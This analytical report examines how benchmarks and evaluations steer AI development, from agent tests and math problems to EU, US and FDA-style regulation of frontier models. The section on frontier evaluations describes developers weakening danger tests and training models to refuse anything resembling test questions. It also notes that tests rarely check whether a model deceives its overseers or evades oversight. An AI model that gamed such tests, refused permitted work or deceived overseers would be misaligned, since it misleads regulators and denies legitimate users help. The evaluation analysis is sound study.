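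### What tests of AI agents cover

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using software such as a web browser. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with the work that Americans do. The researchers sampled about 10,000 of the 72,342 tasks and had a language model match each one to the fields and skills in a US government database covering 1,016 occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

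Most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields received very little, even those where people work mostly on a computer.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks were just as uneven in the skills they tested. They concentrated on finding information and working with computers, which together account for about 5% of employment when each job is weighted by how much it relies on those skills. Few tested interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

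Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience explains the pattern better than economic value does, because benchmark designers favor tasks that are simple to specify and verify. If so, ease of certification has steered the designers. Wang and colleagues assume that it steers developers too. They describe benchmarks as a main driver of agent development but don't examine what any company trained its models to do.

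Counting examples also gives a small, influential benchmark less weight than a large one that few people use. GDPval, in which experts grade work from many professions, has only 220 tasks but covers as many fields as any benchmark in the study. And programming is less narrow than its share of employment suggests, since every other field uses software.

The range of tests is also widening. *JobBench* (2026) describes several recent benchmarks based on professional work, including GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (which scores complete freelance projects), and a test of legal and financial reasoning. In a near reversal of the usual complaint, it objects that their designers chose tasks mainly for their economic value, which frames AI as a replacement for workers.

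### Famous problems as a benchmark

During 2026, AI systems solved a series of well-known open problems in mathematics, and companies released several of the proofs in a form that a computer can check. OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers called one of them among the most important unsolved problems in group theory, the study of symmetry, and said he hadn't necessarily expected to see another of the ten solved in his lifetime.

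In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding. A person who solved one had usually found new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years explaining, simplifying and teaching them. An AI system can supply the solution without the rest of that process. The medalists add that companies often rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work.

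Gowers noticed that nearly all the results that had attracted the most attention by early September were counterexamples, which show that a conjecture is false but may explain little else. He also pointed out that the models can prove difficult statements.

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two criticisms of the statement. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that machine-checked proofs give them more to build on. He said people can work out afterwards which results are worth understanding. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the statement that understanding matters more than results. But he said that universities had rewarded mathematicians for producing papers for decades, and that mathematicians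 had therefore adopted the wrong measure before AI companies did.

Some direct testimony from the dispute suggests that publicity affects which problems people use AI to solve. Tao, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, wrote that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. He worries that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas as a result. This form of herding resembles the waste in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, in which competitors rush to solve a good problem that could have waited.

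The medalists don't say what the companies would have worked on if famous problems had brought no attention. The companies might have spent the same computing power on tools that help mathematicians understand one another's work, or they might have chosen another contest.

### More code than software

AI developers have had more checkable training material in programming than in any other area, and AI's effects on programming are now large enough to measure. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The study matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work alone.

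| Measure of output | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases of finished software rose by 30%. The number of new apps increased in three of the four online stores the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

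This is roughly what we would expect if training had made models better at producing code that passes tests than at producing software that people want. Demirer and colleagues instead attribute it to the human work of reviewing code, approving it and deciding when to release it, which hasn't sped up as much. They estimate that extra AI output is a poor substitute for this work, so even unlimited free code would increase releases by only a limited amount.

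Review might be slow because people have too little time, because AI code that passes its tests still contains problems that a person has to find, or both. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. They couldn't tell whether the new apps were poor or users hadn't found them, and their data leave out software that companies write for internal use.

The study compares programmers with and without AI tools, not AI companies that faced different tests. It can therefore show that an easily counted measure exaggerates the benefit of a tool, but not that the measure influenced how anyone built the tool.

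### Abilities that rise together

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, including those in different subjects. If developers improved only what they were tested on, we might expect models to be strong in some subjects and weak in others. Epoch AI ranked models on each of a set of benchmarks and found a typical correlation of 0.73 between rankings, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as within a category (0.79). This agreement is the basis for the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one score.

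The agreement may arise because models have a single underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

After accounting for general capability, which explained about half of the variation in scores, the analysis found a weaker second pattern that favors the view that abilities are separate. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did unusually well at tasks that involve using a computer and unusually badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic was known at the time for concentrating on coding agents, so its priorities apparently shaped what its models could do. Steering can work only if priorities have this effect. But the pattern was only borderline significant, and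 newer models have since replaced the ones that showed it.

The correlations also have a simpler cause. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything, so scores on any two benchmarks that include both will correlate. People also write benchmarks with existing models in mind, which further biases the correlations. *General capability*, a forum post, describes benchmarks as "substantially endogenous to the models" for this reason.

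The index's main limitation for the steering question is that all its numbers come from benchmarks. It can't include abilities that nobody has found a way to score, so it can't show whether they are improving as fast as the abilities that benchmarks measure.

Some evidence comes from tasks that are slow or expensive to score. In November 2026 OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, with specialized models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests then found signs that some of the proteins attached to their targets. On forecasting questions from May to August 2026, the platform Metaculus found no statistically significant difference between a team of the ten best AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. Neither task is as easy to certify as arithmetic, because forecasts can take months to resolve and protein designs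 need laboratory tests. Both can eventually be checked against real outcomes, though, which may never be possible for career advice.

Results are less favorable for ordinary office work. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page on November 17, 2026, describes a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its index. One organization's tasks are a small sample, and the models may improve on them quickly. Still, the result means that a model can lead on the combined benchmarks without being able to replace Epoch's staff.

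A focus on checkable problems is harmful only when it draws effort away from something more valuable, and sometimes the checkable problems are the most valuable ones. Nguyen mentions the problem of finding a ship's longitude, for which governments offered large rewards. A navigator could check a proposed method against a known position, and a good method saved lives. The open problems that Gowers praised were famous because mathematicians considered them important, long before anyone used them to rate AI. Better programming tools can speed up work in every field that depends on software.

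### Whether checkable training improves other work

Experiments on small models test more directly how much training carries over to other areas. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. The training method seemed to matter more than the model's size or design.

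To check this, the researchers trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. Another learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Type of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
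| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The 51.0 is the average of the four scores that the researchers list. They print 60.0, which appears to be an error.)

Both copies got much better at mathematics. On the tests in the last row, the copy that learned by imitation lost more than half of its ability, while the copy that learned from rewards improved. So gains from training on checkable tasks can carry over to other tasks, at least with the right method.

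However, even the tests in the last row have right answers. They involve answering questions about a passage, following precise instructions or recognizing false statements. More than half of the improvement on these tests came from a single one, on which the untrained model had scored only 10%. The experiment shows that mathematics training helps with other checkable tasks, but it did not test whether the training helps with tasks that have no right answer.

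In a study that included open-ended conversation, Yin and colleagues trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. Another language model judged the conversations in two standard tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, by comparing each response with one from a reference model.

| Training | Mathematics score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
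| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with answers checked by a program | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half of each, all scored by a reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half of each, with mathematics checked by a program | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Mathematics training greatly improved conversation, achieving 45% of the gain from conversation training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. But each mathematics prompt replaced a conversation prompt, and training on conversation directly would have improved it more. Steering can therefore leave an unmeasured ability weaker than it would otherwise have been, even while that ability improves.

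Training on more questions with checkable answers did not close the gap. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many such questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the copy trained only on mathematics.

The last two rows show a small version of the conflict in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Both copies received the same prompts. Using a program to check the mathematics raised the mathematics score by 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5, although it barely changed the Arena-Hard score.

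Training models on conversation improved their performance in mathematics almost as much as training them on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems. A developer might therefore get most of the improvement on tasks with checkable answers without concentrating on those tasks. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already recognize some aspects of correct reasoning.

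These results may not hold for frontier models. The main experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters and took about three hours each. The model had no earlier training as an assistant, so part of the gain in conversation may come from learning to answer a request at all, which almost any reward would teach. Frontier models are past that stage, and their developers train them on both kinds of task. The two conversation tests rely on another language model's judgments, which are only a proxy for whether a person got useful help.

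### Which evidence shows steering

Nobody has compared the same frontier developers under two sets of public tests, as Rogers did for device makers under two sets of FDA rules, so the evidence for steering is indirect. The evidence that training costs steer development is stronger than the evidence that published scores do. Developers began reinforcement learning for reasoning with tasks that programs could check, then paid to make other tasks checkable. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that this choice of tasks affects which abilities improve most.

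The best evidence on whether published scores steer AI development is Tao's account of mathematics, where attention to a problem seems to attract AI effort. But this evidence comes from observers in one field, and much of the attention goes to famous problems that have no leaderboard.

The gap between commits and releases and the poor results on Epoch's office tasks are weaker evidence, because both would also appear if models were improving at everything but people noticed progress sooner where it was easy to count. The benchmark study shows where people look for progress, and the explanation it gives applies most directly to the people who write the tests.

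If publicity mainly attracts developers, a respected test of legal or managerial work could change their priorities by itself. If the cost of training matters more, the test will have much less effect unless it comes with an affordable way to score the many thousands of attempts a model makes while it learns.

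## How frontier evaluations could avoid favoring easy tasks

Frontier developers advertise tests on which their models score high, such as tests of programming or legal reasoning. Developers and governments also test for abilities that could do serious damage, such as helping a beginner make a virus, and on those tests a low score is better. Both kinds of test can favor what is easy to measure, but they distort development in different ways.

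Developers benefit from scoring higher on a usefulness test, so they shift effort toward the tested tasks, much as a worker does when only one of two tasks is measured. Evaluators make this worse when they choose only questions that a program can grade. This probably slows progress on everything else.

A developer benefits when a test for dangerous abilities finds none. It can get that result by making the model safer, but also by giving the model few attempts, writing poor prompts or running a study too small to detect an effect. It might also train the model to refuse anything that resembles a test question, which would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to attackers. Evaluators can easily ask a model for facts about pathogens, but they need to do much more work to find out whether it would deceive its overseers. If they skip the harder test, nobody may notice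 a dangerous ability until someone uses it.

### Current rules and proposals

The European Union's AI Act openly favors some narrow tasks. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and grading students, and puts extra duties on companies that sell software for them. A program for one of these uses can be exempt if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as spotting duplicate applications, and poses no significant risk. Programs that profile individuals don't qualify. A company that makes hiring software therefore has a reason to build a tool that sorts applications instead of one that assesses candidates. Lawmakers may welcome this, since a sorting tool is less likely to treat someone unfairly. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses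 like these.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can do so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out one process for both the EU rules and California's law on frontier models. It applies to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally.

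US federal oversight relies more on voluntary agreements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Cato Institute argues that a separate federal testing scheme, also nominally voluntary, has worked like a licence. When Anthropic gave more people access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, and Anthropic had to shut the models down for weeks. Cato complains that outsiders did not know what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Not knowing what the test is prevents developers from concentrating on an easy one, but also from preparing evidence for a hard one.

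In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The FDA reviews a finished product, but an official deciding whether to block training would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, using tests of earlier models and the developer's plans.

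OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as organized arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release or use in a particular way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyze rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

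A safety case can use any kind of evidence, so it suits risks for which no standard test exists. But the developer also chooses which claims to defend. Viz.ai claimed only that its stroke alert saved time, which it could show with stored scans. An AI developer could likewise defend a modest claim and leave out a more important one. A reviewer would need the authority to say that the developer had defended the wrong claim.

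### Applying FDA-style approval to frontier AI

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests before its next step and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. A law that only requires companies to publish test results would not qualify, but Amodei's proposal would qualify if developers had to run tests and officials used the results to decide whether to block training.

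Combining testing with a veto makes companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. A drug company also has a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it expects to earn more from its newest products than from its old ones. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the regulator's decision.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works for drugs because several conditions hold. The regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule, and the company responsible for it. It can see that trials are taking place, and a company would struggle to sell a new drug in secret. Researchers also know most of what could go wrong and can estimate how likely it is. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage.

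Frontier AI meets these conditions less well. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the product is hard to define, its possible harms are deeply uncertain, its risks can spread, and many separate organizations are involved in making and using a model. A customer can give an approved model new tools or train it further, and it isn't clear whether the approval should still apply. If nobody can put a probability on a harm, the regulator has no obvious number to compare with a safety limit.

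Even a regulator with full legal powers could steer development if it couldn't measure some dangers. Officials would have to hold models back until someone could measure those dangers, or approve models based on the dangers they could measure. The second policy would give developers little reason to work on the unmeasured dangers. Carpenter and Ezell don't say whether approval regulation is the best system, even for medicine, and recommend that governments experiment and improve their tests. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval rules for frontier AI, but lists steps that governments should seriously pursue before applying them.

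### What popular tests leave out

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six popular question sets with the risks in the EU code. A language model sorted 194,955 questions by the ability or tendency each one tested, and its sorting agreed well with that of experts on a sample of 597 questions. The paper then matched the abilities and tendencies to the code's four main risks.

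| Risk in the EU code | Questions linked to it | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The questions test even less than these figures suggest. Only 17 of the 3,396 questions in the second row cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Most of the questions linked to loss of control come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. None of the six sets has a question on whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research. That includes Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set that experts wrote for frontier models.

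The 88.2% for manipulation is too high. Prandi and colleagues added together the counts for several categories, so one question can count more than once. Most of the total comes from hallucination questions, which include ordinary factual questions because a model can get them wrong. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, supplies 115,700 of the questions. Its official test has only about 14,000, so most of the others appear to be practice questions included in the download.

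The study also leaves out specialist tests such as SecureBio, a biology safety test that Prandi and colleagues list among those OpenAI and Anthropic use but didn't include in the six. A zero in their results therefore means only that popular question sets miss a danger, which other tests may still cover. Even so, a regulator that accepted popular benchmarks as proof of safety could receive thousands of results that reveal almost nothing about loss of control.

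### Written questions and laboratory work

A danger can be hard to measure even when specialist question sets exist for it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

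Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but chance could explain the difference. AI users generally got further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show physical techniques better than text does.

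A similar comparison using computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' average accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Average scores on one coding task rose from 0.17 to 0.78, but AI made no clear difference on a set of long-form virology questions.

The laboratory trial took far more work than a written test. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each and spent about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their time would cost about $450,000, before staff, equipment or materials. Developers released two new models during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published six months after it ended, whereas a written test can produce a score for a new model within hours.

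The laboratory result doesn't prove the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people without AI to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

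A regulator could stop developers from benefiting from small trials by requiring them to rule out an increase in danger above a set limit. A weak study would fail that requirement, whereas it helps a developer pass if the developer only has to report no significant increase. The combined estimate from this trial would rule out a threefold increase but not a twofold one, so under a twofold limit the developer would have to recruit more people.

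Written tests could then serve as a first screen. If they tend to overstate how much a model helps beginners, a model that scores low probably gives them little help, and its developer can skip the laboratory trial. But Hong and colleagues note that leading models already beat experts on several biology tests, so few frontier models would score low enough to skip the trial, and regulators would still need quicker versions of it.

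### Test methods and prizes for hard tasks

A regulator could write test methods for tasks that developers avoid. Stern found that FDA reviews of several device types became about 40% shorter after the agency published guidance, and an accepted surrogate endpoint seems to have made research on slow blood cancers more attractive. For legal advice, a regulator might collect old cases, specify which experts should grade the answers, and set a passing standard. It would pay for this work once, so developers wouldn't each have to repeat it.

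Developers could also use a good scoring method to train their models, but if the method is bad, the whole industry may train its models to the wrong standard. A regulator who accepted client satisfaction as proof of good legal advice would encourage developers to build models that tell clients what they want to hear. It would help to publish the method but keep the questions secret and replace them often.

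Prizes can also make neglected tasks more attractive. In the earlier example with two researchers, each expected to gain 6.25 more by sharing the better problem than by working alone on the neglected one. Since a researcher working alone succeeds half the time, a prize of slightly more than 12.5 for solving the neglected problem would make one of them switch. The prize would cost the sponsor about 6.25 on average and raise the expected value of the research by 12.5.

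The sponsor would have to know which problem was neglected, what a solution would be worth, and how to recognize success. The need to recognize success means prizes can favor easily certified tasks too. Judges can confirm that a model has solved an equation much more easily than they can confirm that it gives good career advice. For tasks like career advice, the sponsor might do better to start by offering a prize for a convincing test.

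### Approval in stages

Regulators could approve a model in stages, so that its developer can start selling it before all the evidence is in. A regulator might let a model draft legal documents under a lawyer's supervision, compare the results with those of lawyers working alone, and then decide whether to let the public use it directly. This would help with tasks where the evidence takes years to collect, because the developer could earn money in the meantime. Germany does something similar when it provisionally lists health apps.

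The regulator would have to pay for careful monitoring or make the developer do so, because everyday use may reveal as little about a model as it apparently did about stents in Europe. User complaints wouldn't be enough, since a client may never discover a flaw in a contract.

Staged review works less well for severe dangers. A regulator can take a drug off the market, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A model could also cause harm during training or while the developer's staff use it. The first review for those risks would have to come before release, as it does in OpenAI's internal process and in Amodei's proposal.

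### Assessing the developer

The FDA has tried reviewing software companies as well as their products. Nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, joined its precertification pilot in 2017. The FDA planned to examine how each company handled matters such as product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity, then review products faster for companies that did well.

The pilot ended in 2022 without becoming permanent. FDA concluded in its final report that it would need new legal powers to put the approach into practice. Under existing law it could try the approach only on De Novo devices, which left few products to study, and it couldn't make the companies provide more information than the law already required. The pilot therefore never properly tested whether well-run companies make better software, though it did show that an assessment is weak if the company can decide what to share.

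Frontier developers are now letting outside evaluators assess them while embedded in the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI started these assessments in November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI has set rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators.

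Assessors inside a company might notice a danger test that the developer stopped running, or an important ability that nobody was measuring. The main expense is a few skilled people and their secure access. But the assessors depend on the company's cooperation and may hesitate to criticize it. OpenAI has supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. These bills could reduce that dependence if the standards protected auditors who reported bad news.

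Even a trustworthy company can build a bad product, much as FDA argued when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. Assessing the developer can help a regulator decide how much to trust the developer's test results, but the regulator would still need results for each model.

### Drawing test areas at random

Suppose an evaluator has tests for ten task areas but can run only two of them. Each point a model gains in a tested area earns its developer an extra $1 million in sales. If the evaluator announces the two areas in advance, a 10-point improvement is worth $10 million in either one and nothing in the other eight. If it draws two areas at random after developers submit their models, each area has a 20% chance of being tested, so the same improvement is worth an average of $2 million in any area.

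| | Announced area | Area left out | Any area with a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for 10 more points | $10 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Worth doing if it costs $1 million? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worth doing if it costs $3 million? | Yes | No | No |

The draw makes the $1 million improvement worthwhile in all ten areas but the $3 million improvement unprofitable in all of them, so an equal draw can still favor easy tasks. The evaluator could give hard areas a better chance of selection. With a 40% chance, for example, the $3 million improvement would bring in $4 million on average.

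Random draws also make the scores noisier. A model that scores 80 in five areas and 40 in the other five averages 60, so it should fail if the pass mark is 75. If the evaluator draws only two areas, there is a 22% chance that both are strong ones and the model passes. Drawing four areas cuts that chance to about 2% but doubles the number of tests. The rules would also have to limit repeat attempts, because a model submitted for three separate two-area draws would have a 53% chance of passing at least once.

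Evaluators should test for every severe danger but choose the questions or scenarios at random, because drawing two dangers out of ten would leave each one untested 80% of the time. Random selection also can't include areas that nobody knows how to test, so this approach depends on someone first writing methods for the hard tasks.

### Recording dropped claims

Harrison.ai has complained that the FDA doesn't systematically track how products become narrower during review. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by having developers register the claims they hope to make and the tests they plan to run. It would later publish what they dropped or changed, and why.

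Hong and colleagues similarly registered their trial before it began. Later, but before they knew which group had done better, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They reported the change and explained that the amount of material they could provide had limited what participants could produce, so readers can judge whether the change was reasonable.

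A public register would be cheap to run, but companies could learn to register only modest plans. They may also worry that a dropped claim would look like a failure or reveal a trade secret. A regulator could reduce these problems by delaying publication or releasing only totals. For danger tests, the regulator at least should see every dropped plan, since a company may have stopped a test because the early results looked bad.

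### Which medical lessons carry over

Medical AI offers lessons for testing frontier models. A medical program may look for 124 findings, and an evaluator may check a model for ten dangers. In both cases a good average can hide a serious failure, so regulators should ask for a separate result for each finding or danger. The Stockholm study of brain-bleed detectors also shows the value of testing rival products on the same cases. This is easier with frontier models, because an evaluator can give every model the same new questions on the same day.

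Lessons about cost from medical software apply less well to frontier models. A $450,000 trial could stop a medical start-up from adding a rare finding to its software, but it would hardly affect a leading AI developer's budget. Time is a bigger obstacle for these developers, since customers may have stopped using a model by the time a months-long trial ends. High testing costs could still discourage smaller developers from training their own frontier models.

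Frontier AI has no close equivalent to predicates, because developers don't normally get permission to sell a model by showing that it resembles an older one. That could change if regulators began accepting copies of earlier safety cases. Companies would then have a reason to build models that fit a safety case someone else had already made.

FDA can also limit a product to a few findings, while a general model usually reaches customers with abilities that nobody has tested. Approving a model for legal drafting wouldn't stop people from asking it about medicine or biology. And when FDA weighs a stroke alert's benefits against its risks, both mostly affect the same patients. If a frontier model helps someone start an epidemic, the victims may include people who have never used it, so a high score for usefulness can't make up for a failed danger test.
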